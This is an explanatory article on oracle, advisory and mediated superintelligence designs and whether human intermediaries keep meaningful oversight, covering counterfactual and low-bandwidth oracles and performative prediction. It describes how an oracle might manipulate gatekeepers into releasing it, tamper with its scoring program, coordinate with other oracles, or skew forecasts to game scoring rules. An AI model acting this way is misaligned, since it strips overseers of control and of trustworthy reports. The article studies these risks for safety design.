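# Human intermediaries between a superintelligence and the world: advisory, oracle and mediated designs, and whether they preserve meaningful oversight

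## The designs and the test of meaningful oversight

A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* supplied much of the field's vocabulary, describes superintelligences as intellects that "greatly outperform the best current human minds" across many general domains. Wilks (2019) points out that Bostrom concedes this definition is vague. Breadth is the most important part of it, since machines have long beaten people at narrow tasks such as arithmetic and chess.

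A superintelligence would have great power to direct the future, and its goals might be flawed. One family of proposals would let it answer, predict or design, but not act. *Thinking inside the box* (2012) examines the strictest version, an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions, and concludes that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. The system's output reaches the world through an intermediary, the person or group who reads it and decides what to do about it. The protection is only as good as the intermediary's ability to make that decision well.

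### Four types of system

Bostrom sorts superintelligent systems into four types: oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools. Suppose a health ministry wants one of them to stop an epidemic.

An oracle only answers questions, so a ministry facing an epidemic cannot order it to end the outbreak. The ministry can ask how to end it, and the oracle might reply with a vaccine design and a schedule for closing schools. The ministry then decides whether to make the vaccine. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, gives the pocket calculator as an example of an existing oracle that is superhuman in one narrow field.

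A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. If told to stop the epidemic, it would book the factories and ship the doses itself. The result depends on how it interprets "stop", because an epidemic also ends when there is nobody left to infect. Bostrom would therefore prefer a genie that follows its owner's intentions rather than the exact words of the command.

A sovereign acts autonomously in the world, without waiting for requests, in pursuit of objectives that may be very long-range. If its objective were the health of the population, it might start responding to the outbreak before the ministry had heard of it, and would then move on to whatever it ranked next. An AI that did an ordinary office job on its own initiative would also count as a sovereign.

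Bostrom defines a tool as a system not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was probably not the first to discuss this kind of AI, but his 2012 post about it prompted many responses. *Superintelligence 16*, the next instalment of the reading group, quotes the post at length. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to take or ignore. In his scheme, both a tool and an agent first calculate which action would maximise some quantity. The agent then executes that action, while the tool displays it with a summary of the likely consequences and the alternatives. For the epidemic, a tool would score thousands of possible measures by expected deaths and show the ministry a ranking. An official who disliked the top entry could change the settings and run the tool again.

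An oracle and a tool may look identical to the ministry using them. The dispute is over how they work internally. Karnofsky held that a tool has no overarching aim, so there is no reason to expect trickery in what it displays. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, had argued against an earlier version of the same hope. He wrote that to answer hard questions, a system must decide what to learn and how to think, and must pick a very few good answers out of an enormous space of bad ones, all of which already requires goals.

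*Superintelligence 16* adds a distinction that bears more directly on the intermediary than the labels do. A system can search for the plan that would best end the epidemic, or for the words that would lead to the epidemic ending once an official had read them. A search over plans ranks an excellent plan first even if it sounds appalling, and the official can turn it down. In a search over words, persuading the official is part of what raises the score. The official might still miss something perverse in a plan, but a search over plans would not have favoured hiding it.

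The types overlap. Bostrom allows that a genie might describe what it is about to do before doing it, which would make it behave rather like an oracle that can also act. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, classes oracles as a subtype of genie. Bostrom also thinks that each type could more or less emulate the others, so that the types differ in their approach to control rather than in their ultimate abilities, and that their order of safety is less obvious than it seems.

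*Superintelligence 15* proposes looking instead at two underlying scales: how goal-directed a system is, and how much continuing say people have in what it does. The second scale gives three designs. In an advisory design, the system recommends or predicts, while people choose and carry out the action. Oracles and tools are advisory. In an autonomous design, the system chooses and carries out actions without people approving each one. Sovereigns work this way, as do genies without a preview once they have their orders. In a mediated design, the system's thinking or outputs must pass through people, often a group, as a built-in stage. Bostrom's list has no separate category for mediated designs.

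### The path of an answer

In the advisory version of the epidemic example, an official types a question and the system computes a reply. A filter then limits what may leave the system. It might pass only a yes or a no, or a choice from a fixed list, or it might block anything that resembles instructions for making a pathogen. The intermediary reads what comes through and accepts it, rejects it or asks again. If the answer is accepted, someone acts on it, for example by starting up a vaccine plant, and the number of cases falls or doesn't. Engineers may then use those results, or the official's rating of the answer, to adjust the system before the next question.

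That last step creates a feedback loop in which the system learns from the reactions of the intermediary who is supposed to check it. If the engineers reward the system whenever cases fall, training favours whatever made cases fall, including whatever got the official to agree. If they reward high ratings, training favours answers that officials like.

People can also work on the return leg. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight from systemic oversight. A radiologist provides real-time oversight by correcting an AI-written report on one patient. Developers provide systemic oversight by watching results over many patients, noticing when the system drifts and retraining it. In the ministry, the official at the desk can block one bad vaccine design, but keeping the system from proposing a similar design next month requires someone with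 access to its training.

### Where people can stand

A person can be placed at three points in a single pass along the path. The deepest is inside the system's thinking. The system might draw up the broad strategies against the epidemic, then pause while a panel decides how many weeks of lost schooling it would accept to prevent a death. Only then would the system work out a plan. The panel shapes the answer before it exists, but does so by replying to questions the system has framed. Oversight research covers this position much less than the other two. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as monitoring a system's operation and output and intervening when needed, which describes someone observing the system from outside.

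A person can also be required to approve the answer before it is acted on, like the official who signs the order for the vaccine. Or the roll-out can run automatically while an operator watches a dashboard and can press a button to stop it.

Engineers and military planners have shorthand for these last two arrangements. A human is "in the loop" if nothing happens until that person approves, and "on the loop" if the action goes ahead unless that person steps in. If the person falls asleep, the vaccine stays in the freezer under the first arrangement and goes out under the second.

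In *Losing the Loop*, written at the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) give a finer scale of five levels. At the first, the machine gathers data and the human decides directly. At the third, which they call supervisory autonomy, the machine carries out limited tasks and the human has authority to intervene, which is roughly "on the loop". At the fifth, people exercise only strategic oversight, through design, testing and doctrine laid down well before execution. The second level, advisory AI, is the most relevant to an oracle. The human remains the primary authority, but the machine's framing starts to shape what the human sees before any deliberation begins. Annett and Giordano report that decision-support systems in military intelligence and surveillance have already narrowed the options people believed they had before review started. They give no figures, so the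 size of the effect is unknown, but an official who chooses carefully among three measures has no say over a fourth that the system never presented.

### What the human step should add

The most obvious benefit of a human intermediary is the veto, because a person who can refuse an answer can keep the worst ones from taking effect. Another clear benefit is time. Annett and Giordano call the delays that used to force commanders to pause and reflect "friction," and they regard its loss as a danger in itself. While the vaccine order waits for a signature, someone can run a small trial or show the design to a rival laboratory, which may catch a mistake before the order is carried out.

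Another reason to have a person there is accountability, because somebody has to answer for the decision afterwards. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) collects further hopes from the literature, including that people may be better than machines at weighing ethical considerations and social norms, and at judging unusual individual cases. For instance, an official might know that the district the system proposes to seal off is home to a minority that an earlier government locked up, and that the police could not enforce the plan there without bloodshed.

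*Superintelligence 15* describes a limit to this hope. Suppose the system is mistaken about human values and is about to cause a disaster. Its full plan is far too long for a person to read, so the system has to summarise it, and the person will notice the fatal detail only if the summary draws attention to it. This works when the system recognises that a feature of the plan might trouble people but is unsure whether it would. If the system is wrong about what people value and has no sign of its mistake, it has no particular reason to include the detail in the summary.

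The most ambitious claim is that people and machines can correct each other's biases, since they tend to err in different ways. Gaube and colleagues rank the possible benefits by how hard they are to achieve. In a handover, the human takes over when the machine fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Error detection is harder because the human must spot a bad output and decide whether to override it. Synergy, where the pair does better than either alone, requires the human to intervene on the bad outputs and leave the good ones alone.

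Sterz and colleagues cite a case in which combining human and machine judgment worked. For a classification task, the machine proposes a set of labels that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. The machine decides if the set has only one label, and a person picks one if it has several. This made the joint decisions more accurate on certain tasks, but it did so by restricting the person's choice to the labels the machine had proposed.

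Critics find little evidence that people and machines reliably decide better together than apart. People show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, and at other times they overrule a machine that was right. Developers also build many of these systems because human experts make mistakes, then appoint the same experts to catch the systems' mistakes. This problem is most extreme with a superintelligence, because the human reviewer is by definition worse than the machine at nearly everything under review.

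### Four conditions

A design can therefore formally include a human step that changes nothing. Sterz and colleagues offer a way to identify such cases. They treat "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as synonyms and take its purpose to be reducing risk. A person can reliably reduce risk only with causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions, and someone who signs every decision can still lack any of these.

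Causal power is the power to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. An official who signs a release form for each batch of vaccine would lack it if the warehouse software shipped the batches whether or not the forms were signed. Sterz and colleagues call such choices pseudo-options. Their examples are a stop button that doesn't work and a workplace that ignores the human's actions by default. An unattractive option, such as halting a whole production line, is still real if it works.

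Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and which intervention would help. An official who cannot read a protein sequence will sign a harmful vaccine design as readily as a good one. Overseers do not need perfect knowledge, but technical knowledge alone may not be enough. An overseer who understands the biology but has no idea how a community will react to a quarantine can miss a risk just as large.

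Self-control is the ability to decide on a course of action and follow through with it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a job overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which is so uneventful that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. An official approving four hundred quarantine orders in a night shift still has the authority and training by the three hundredth, but has no attention left. A person can act quickly and still have self-control. Sterz and colleagues hold that a worker who slams the stop button by reflex as a robot arm swings towards a colleague has made a real decision.

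An overseer has fitting intentions if they want to do the job the role exists for. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist overseer of a university admissions system who overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. Less extreme failures are probably more common. For example, an official who must justify every override in writing, but not approvals, may approve an answer they know is wrong.

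They warn of role conflicts in which the person who oversees a system also uses it to make decisions, such as a personnel manager who must guard against unfair rankings but also wants the best-ranked candidates. Advisory designs almost inevitably create this conflict, because the user of an oracle is usually also its overseer. The ministry, for example, asked for a cure because it badly wants one, but it must also be willing to refuse one.

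The four conditions also clarify what accountability can mean. On the account that Sterz and colleagues adopt, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible, so effective oversight is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. On this account, the official whose forms the warehouse ignores is not responsible for the shipments, despite the signature. Gaube and colleagues describe the result as an illusion of human control, in which people have the responsibility but not the agency to prevent harm. A signature can give an organisation somebody to blame without giving it oversight.

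All four conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much is enough, since overseeing a factory robot requires different things from overseeing an admissions system. They wrote about present-day high-risk systems, not superintelligence, and their definition concerns individuals, though they say it could be adapted to groups. One can still ask of any design with a human intermediary whether that person can change the outcome, understands what matters, remains in control of their own judgement, and intends to use it.

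### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law has put part of this into a legal duty. Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, deals with human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a class that depends on what a system is for and not on how intelligent it is. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, such systems must be open to effective oversight by people while in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider, the firm that puts the system on the market, must supply it in a form that enables the overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

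- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output
- interpret that output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt, with a stop button or something similar

Under a stricter statutory rule for remote biometric identification, no one may act on a match until at least two competent people, serving as intermediaries, have separately confirmed it. EU or national law may waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum.

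Sterz and colleagues compared a nearly final version of Article 14 with their four conditions. The powers to override and to stop the system correspond to causal power and self-control, and the duties about understanding and interpretation correspond to epistemic access. They found a gap in epistemic access, because the article covers the system's output but never mentions its input. Fitting intentions have little direct equivalent because the law regulates conduct rather than motives, though its penalties do give people a reason to behave. The article is also worded in terms of enabling people to oversee the system, so it does little about a case where a provider supplies a working override to an overseer who never intends to use it.

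None of it binds anyone yet. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 14. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The rules were postponed partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

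## Limiting what an oracle can gain from its answers

Article 14 concerns the people around a system and the controls they hold, but those controls do little if the system can persuade people not to use them. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined this problem for oracles in *Thinking inside the box*. An oracle that has any goal can pursue it through its answers, because answers change what people do. Imagine that the health ministry's oracle earns a point for each correct forecast. It could earn more points with more computers, so it would gain more from an answer that leads officials to buy it computers than from an equally accurate answer that doesn't. It could do this without malice or false statements. Informal role-plays, in which people playing a confined AI sometimes persuaded others to let them out, raised the same worry.

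*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion paper, lists some of the means available to an oracle. It could offer its gatekeeper a world without poverty or disease, exploit rivalries between institutions, or supply a brilliant technology with a hidden flaw. Even if the oracle plotted nothing, a society that had come to depend on its answers might not dare to switch it off.

The companion paper still favours oracles over autonomous systems. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each build different values into an autonomous AI, but they could all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately, which leaves designers with much less to specify. That agreement covers only the oracle's design, since communists and libertarians would ask it different questions and use the answers differently. According to the paper, physical confinement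 is fairly well understood, and most further progress on precautions is likely to come from work on the oracle's motives.

### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assumed the worst about those motives. Their hypothetical oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, maximises its reward, and can escape its box only through its answers. At least one message it could send would lead people to set it free, and freedom would bring it the highest possible reward. The oracle would therefore send such a message whatever question it was asked.

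One remedy is to shut the oracle down, without a reward, before anyone reads its answer. This removes its incentive to manipulate the reader, but also its incentive to answer correctly, so it could reply with gibberish. Armstrong and O'Rorke keep the shutdown but reward the oracle only in a small share of cases, in which nobody reads the answer.

Suppose the ministry asks how many people will be infected on 1 March. The oracle outputs a number, and a random draw then decides what happens to it. Ninety-nine times in a hundred, say, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and officials read the number afterwards. In the hundredth case the number goes into a sealed store and no official ever sees it. On 1 March a program looks up the true count in a source that the designers chose in advance, marks the stored number against it and pays the reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this rare case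 an erasure. The whole reward is

R = I_E S(F, o)

Here o is the oracle's answer and F is the quantity it has to predict, the number of infections. E is the erasure, and I_E is 1 if it happens and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, which scores forecasts so that reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. A common choice is the negative squared error, −(F − o)².

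Without an erasure the reward is always zero, so the oracle's expected reward is the probability of an erasure, P(E), multiplied by its expected mark if one happens. Write E(F | E) for the expected value of F given an erasure. Under the squared-error rule, the expected reward is then

−P(E) × [Var(F | E) + (E(F | E) − o)²]

Var(F | E) is the variance, which measures how uncertain the number of infections remains even for a perfect forecaster. Nobody reads o in an erasure, so o cannot change how many people fall ill. The oracle's answer therefore affects neither the variance nor E(F | E). It affects only the last term, which is zero when o = E(F | E). If 30,000 and 50,000 infections were equally likely when the answer went unread, the best answer would be 40,000. The best answer is the same however rare erasures are, because P(E) multiplies everything in the bracket.

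The oracle no longer gains anything by sending the escape message. If officials read it, the oracle has already shut down with a reward of zero, and if they don't, the message is scored as a forecast and does very badly.

The design does not limit the length of an answer. The ministry can ask many questions at once and add up the marks. It can also ask which district will have the next outbreak and how probable that outcome is. Armstrong and O'Rourke give a version of the scoring rule under which the best expected mark rises with the probability of the outcome named, so the oracle does best by naming the most likely district and giving its true probability.

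### An experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design with 26 fictional companies. If the oracle's forecast stays hidden, company number i makes a profit of 26 − i. If the forecast is revealed, investors and customers react, and the company makes 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast. The oracle was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. It predicted a company's profit from the company's identity and learned only from cases where its forecast stayed hidden.

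Company 20 would earn 6 if nobody saw a forecast, so a fully trained counterfactual oracle forecasts 6. Once people read that forecast, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A self-confirming forecast, one that comes true after publication, must satisfy x = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6x, which gives 10.5. The oracle has no incentive to search for that number, because its reward never depends on a forecast that people have read. Rewarding it for the accuracy of published forecasts would create that incentive.

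During training, the squared error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones, because the oracle kept predicting what each company would earn if nobody saw the forecast. Under the formula, a company's actual profit is 30% above a perfectly trained oracle's published forecast.

The experiment confirms the arithmetic of the reward, but it hardly tests the safety claim. A network of this size, whose only input is a company's number, has no representation of its readers and could not have composed an escape message.

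### What the counterfactual design costs

Officials can use such a forecast only if they remember that it describes what would happen without it. A ministry deciding whether to close schools may want to know how many people will fall ill if it receives no new warning. If the forecast is 40,000 and the ministry acts on it and prevents those infections, the forecast was useful. The same forecast is much less useful to a ministry that wants to know what will happen after its own announcement, since half the population may leave the city in response.

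The design also works only for questions whose answers a program can score later. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has a reason to answer well only if, after its answer is erased, someone tries the treatment and records the result. The ministry would have to commit to running that trial whenever it received no advice.

The oracle also learns slowly. If erasures happen once in a hundred questions, it learns from only 100 of every 10,000 questions, and the ministry goes without answers to those 100. More frequent erasures would speed up learning but withhold more answers.

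After an erasure, officials must not put the same question to a second oracle. If they do, the first oracle can anticipate that they will read the second one's answer, so its best forecast describes a world influenced by that answer. The ministry then gets E(F | E₁), the expected number of infections given only that the first answer stays hidden, instead of the E(F | E₁, E₂) it wanted, the expected number if both stay hidden.

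In *Contest*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle within such limits. Wei Dai suggested having a counterfactual oracle predict the best posts that an AI safety forum would publish over some future period. When the prediction is erased unread, the researchers write their posts as usual and a program scores the prediction by its resemblance to them. Otherwise, the researchers read the prediction and get something like their own future work early. The oracle can therefore help with research, but only by speeding up work they would have done anyway. Another participant in the discussion raised the possibility that a different AI would write some of those future posts to manipulate readers, in which case an accurate oracle would deliver the manipulative posts too.

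### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle lets people read every answer, but it can only choose from a list of answers that its designers are confident are harmless. In the extreme case, it can reply only yes or no. A longer list might contain every message shorter than the shortest dangerous one, although someone has to estimate that length. A limit of 5 bits, or five yes-or-no choices, allows 2⁵ = 32 answers. The oracle would still prefer to send the escape message, but it can't because the list excludes it.

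The reward comes after people have acted on the answer. Suppose the list names the companies on a stock exchange, and the question is which share will do best over the next week. One possible reward is

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of companies on the list and r(o) is the rank that the chosen company achieves. The best performer earns the oracle 1 and the worst earns it 0. With 26 companies, choosing the third best earns 23/25, or 0.92.

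Some questions have no such league table. If the ministry asks which of 30 research projects to fund, it cannot tell from one finished project whether another would have gone better. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both the oracle's choice and a project picked at random, then rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice turns out. The ministry's judgment can be entirely subjective. This lets it ask a much wider range of questions, but it also rewards the oracle for picking projects that impress the judges.

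Because people hear the answer before the outcome arrives, the oracle can gain by making its own forecast come true. Good questions, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call "top answer preserving", have the same best answer whether or not anyone hears it. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely. If the ministry of finance asked which of 32 banks would fail next month and published the reply, depositors might empty whichever bank the oracle named. Each name on the list looks harmless without the question. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* similarly argues that restricting an oracle to "yes", "no" and "undetermined" slows an attempt to manipulate people, but that the oracle can still push them in some direction through the content of its replies.

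The oracle's reward must also depend on only one answer at a time. If it covered a series of questions, the oracle could give answers that were safe individually but dangerous in combination. Using several oracles creates the same danger. Suppose the designers trust messages of up to 5 bits, but a question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each half is one of 32 safe messages, but together they form one of 1,024 messages, and nobody has established that all of those are safe.

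Whether this matters depends on when people mark the answers. If they can verify the first half by itself, they can reward the first oracle and shut it down before starting the second. If they can judge the halves only together, neither oracle has been rewarded when they read the complete message. Each oracle then does best by supplying its half of a message that gets both oracles released. The design therefore suits questions that break into small parts, each of which people can check before asking for the next.

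*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* proposes keeping several oracles apart and asking them all the same question. A lie would work only if every oracle told the same one, which is unlikely if their designs and motives differ and none knows the others' motives. Very similar oracles would offer much less protection.

### Criticism on the Alignment Forum

Wei Dai (2019) restated the counterfactual design in terms of ordinary machine learning in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, a post on the AI safety discussion site Alignment Forum. In supervised learning, a model makes predictions and a training program corrects it by comparing them with known answers. The counterfactual oracle is trained this way continuously, on a random sample of the questions people actually ask. The sample is drawn after the model has answered,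 so the model cannot tell which questions will be used for training and behave well only on those. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* had similarly recommended testing an oracle by checking a random selection of the answers it had already given.

Wei Dai nevertheless thought it wrong or misleading to call the designs "both safe and useful", as Armstrong and O'Rourke had. One danger is that if a hostile AI or government will control the official infection count by 1 March, and the oracle is marked against that count, it may earn its best mark by giving an answer that serves that AI or government. Another danger is that an oracle that cannot predict a human adviser exactly might instead predict one who seems human but has different values.

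Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objected that the marking program is also a physical machine. He argued that if safety depends on making it very hard to hack, the designers again have to contain a system that is looking for ways to hurt them. Wei Dai replied that a program that only compares a stored number with an independently recorded one offers much less to attack than a human reader does.

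The researcher Paul Christiano replied to Turner with an argument about how training works. Gradient descent, the standard training method, makes small changes to a model's internal settings to reduce its error. A model that tampered with the marking and gave itself a perfect score would stop changing, so the method does not push models towards tampering. Christiano saw the problem as one of inner alignment, which is whether the trained model actually pursues the goal it was marked on. A model that would tamper if it got the chance looks the same as an honest one until that chance comes.

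Wei Dai came to think this was harder than it had first seemed. A model that really is trying to reduce the gap between its forecast and the outcome might do so by breaking out and changing the outcome. Training would have to produce a model that reduces the gap while ignoring its own influence on the outcome, which Wei Dai called "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

The participants also disagreed about whether a trained oracle would optimise only for the current question. Christiano held that most current training algorithms optimise performance within a single episode, which here means one question and the score for its answer. Evan Hubinger, also an AI safety researcher, thought that a model with longer-term aims could emerge anyway, because such models might be simpler or easier for training to find. Such a model would defeat the counterfactual design, because its published answers don't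 affect its current reward and it could use them to increase later rewards. The exchange consisted of arguments and did not settle the matter. Later proposals such as Scientist AI, a design for a predictor with no stake in the outcome, try to address the problem through training.

A later post by Rubi and Johannes, *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, argues that a counterfactual oracle is safer only to the extent that it ignores the consequences of its answers. Predicting an imaginary world does not guarantee this. The post compares it to asking a person whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight. The question is about a fictional world, but the person may still choose the answer that will impress their friends in the real world.

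They also doubted that people would obey the rule against asking again. Operators want answers, so after an erasure they are likely to rephrase the question and ask again. Even a separate question on a related subject can leak part of the hidden answer.

Two rival oracles can together produce the self-confirming forecast that the counterfactual design was meant to avoid, even though each has the counterfactual reward. Rubi and Johannes imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle forecasts as if nobody will read its own answer, but takes into account that people will read the other's. With the numbers from the company experiment, if one oracle forecasts 6, the other's best forecast is 7.8. The best reply to 7.8 is 8.88, the best reply to 8.88 is about 9.53, and the sequence climbs towards the self-confirming forecast of 10.5.

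A commenter on Wei Dai's post had already traced this problem to separate random draws. If all the oracles shared one draw, their answers would be withheld at the same time, and each oracle could learn from a world without any of those answers. Rival companies would have to agree to share a draw and keep to the agreement. Rubi and Johannes considered having oracles predict a world in which no oracle could exist, but nobody knows how to train an oracle to do this, since no random draw can produce such a world for it to learn from.

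### The effect on the official's judgement

Of the four conditions for meaningful oversight, the counterfactual design helps self-control most. If training succeeds, the oracle gains nothing by wearing down an official's judgement, so the official can weigh a forecast without a superhuman system trying to persuade them. The design helps epistemic access less. Scores on the hidden answers could show how accurate the oracle has been, but the forecast comes without reasons, and an official who mistakes it for a prediction of what will happen after publication could be badly misled.

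The low-bandwidth design adds some causal power, mainly for whoever writes the list. That person can exclude a dangerous option before the oracle runs, but can also leave out the best one by mistake. A short answer leaves little room for persuasion, which again protects self-control, though an official who has come to rely on the oracle may follow it anyway. Epistemic access suffers most, because an official who receives only "plan 17" cannot examine the reasoning and has to judge the plan from scratch or try it out.

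Neither design gives the official the power to refuse, which has to come from the ministry's rules. The designs also don't ensure that the official has fitting intentions, which the counterfactual design depends on heavily. During an epidemic, an official who badly wants a missing forecast can undo the protection by asking a second oracle.

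## Predictions that influence what they predict

The counterfactual oracle is scored only on forecasts that nobody reads. A forecast that people read may be a performative prediction, one that changes the chance of the event it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the subject, traces the name to "performative utterance", philosophers' term for words that perform an act when spoken, such as a promise. In one of its examples, a family discovers that a model uses the number of books at home to predict how well a child will do at school, and buys more books.

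Some predictions help cause what they predict, as when a forecast of high inflation leads people to buy goods before prices rise. Others make the predicted outcome less likely. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) gives the example of a candidate whose supporters stay home because a forecaster has said the candidate is nearly certain to win.

### How a proper scoring rule rewards honesty

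Suppose a forecaster believes that a bank has a 10% chance of suffering a run. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, the forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever then happens. If it reports a probability r, it scores ln r if there is a run and ln(1 − r) if there isn't. Scores are negative, and zero is perfect. A forecaster whose true belief is q therefore expects

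q ln r + (1 − q) ln(1 − r)

The slope of this expression as r changes is q/r − (1 − q)/(1 − r), which is zero only when r = q. With a belief of 10%, reporting 10% gives an expected score of −0.33, reporting 20% gives −0.36 and reporting 5% gives −0.35. Reporting the true belief gives the highest expected score, which makes the rule proper. Developers train large language models on the same rule with its sign reversed.

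Under this rule, a forecaster maximises its expected score by reporting its belief honestly, but that maximum is higher for some beliefs than for others. An honest forecaster expects −0.69 if it thinks a run is a coin toss, −0.33 if it puts the probability at 90%, and −0.06 at 99%. Every strictly proper rule has a version of this feature, because the honest forecaster's expected score, plotted against its belief, always curves upwards towards at least one extreme. This is harmless in weather forecasting, since nobody can make the weather more predictable by forecasting it. But a forecaster that can influence the event can raise its score by making the event more predictable.

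### A forecast that can start a bank run

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, worked out the consequences. In their main example, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability that a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the published probability is p, the actual probability of a run becomes

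f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Oesterheld and colleagues call a forecast p a fixed point if it is self-confirming, so that f(p) = p. This bank has three, at 10%, 60% and 90%. A forecast of 50% is not a fixed point, because it reassures readers slightly and leaves a 47.6% chance of a run.

An AI that could publish only the three accurate forecasts would have the same expected log score at 10% as at 90%, so the score would give it no reason to prefer a calm town to a panicking one. Its expected score would be lower at 60%, where the outcome is harder to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that when there are two possible outcomes and several fixed points, the best-scoring fixed point is always the lowest or the highest.

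The tie between calm and panic disappears once the AI is free to publish an inaccurate forecast. The formula gives these expected scores:

| Published forecast | Actual chance of a run | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 8.6% | −0.30 |
| 10% | 10% | −0.33 |
| 60% | 60% | −0.67 |
| 90% | 90% | −0.33 |
| 97% | 93.6% | −0.25 |

The best forecast is about 97%. It overstates the danger by only three or four points, so a reader who checked the newspaper's record would find it quite accurate. But a forecast of 10% would have been exactly right, and the bank would probably have survived.

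### How far the best-scoring forecast strays

The same problem arises well beyond the bank example. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for any strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with a single fixed point in which some other forecast scores better. They also show that if people's reactions vary smoothly and the situation is drawn from a suitably random distribution, the highest-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point (leaving aside forecasts that rule out some outcome entirely). If the event's probability were fixed, an honest report would maximize the expected score, and a tiny misreport would barely lower it. But when the forecast influences the event, a misreport also changes the score roughly in proportion to its size, so some misreporting nearly always raises the score.

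They also limit how large the misreport can be. Write G(p) for the expected score of an honest forecaster whose belief is p. Then the best-scoring forecast p satisfies

distance between p and f(p) ≤ L_f L_G / γ

Here L_f is the most the actual probabilities can move per unit change in the forecast, so it measures the forecaster's influence. L_G, the steepest slope of G, measures how much the forecaster gains when the world becomes more predictable. The minimum curvature of G, γ, measures how sharply the rule penalizes a misreport.

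For the squared-error rule with two outcomes, the bound is half of L_f. If raising the forecast by ten percentage points moves the actual probability by at most one point, L_f is 0.1 and the forecast can be wrong by up to five points. Some cases in the simulations reached that limit.

For predictions with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that make the error as small as one likes, but these rules penalize misreports very unevenly. To keep the error below 0.01 when L_f is 1, their rule penalizes the same small misreport about 130,000 times as heavily near a probability of two thirds as near one half. A model trained this way might be much worse at forecasting close calls. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that any rule with the same guarantee has a similar defect.

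With three or more possible outcomes, as in most questions a ministry would put to an oracle, no proper rule can do this. For any proper rule the designers choose, there are public reactions under which every best-scoring forecast misses by at least some minimum amount, and for small L_f that amount grows at least in proportion to L_f. The proof relies on the fact that a forecaster reporting three probabilities, unlike one reporting two, can change its forecast along a line on which G stays the same and lose little accuracy. If the public happens to respond to such changes by behaving more predictably, the forecaster gets a better score.

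Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random situations with five outcomes, using the squared-error rule. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the actual probabilities was 0.10, about the same as moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. These were linear toy models, so they are only a rough guide to what to expect from a real public.

Chan examined whether audits would help. In one of Chan's models, the actual probability moves part of the way towards the forecast. Suppose the chance of an event is 70% and the drift covers a fifth of the gap. Under the squared-error rule with negligible audits, the best forecast is 76.7%, which raises the actual chance to 71.3%. A moderate expected penalty for misreporting lowers the best forecast to 72.5%, and heavier penalties bring it closer to 70%. But Chan's audits are more likely to catch a forecast the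 further it is from the truth, so the auditor must already know much of what the user wanted to ask. Chan also notes that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

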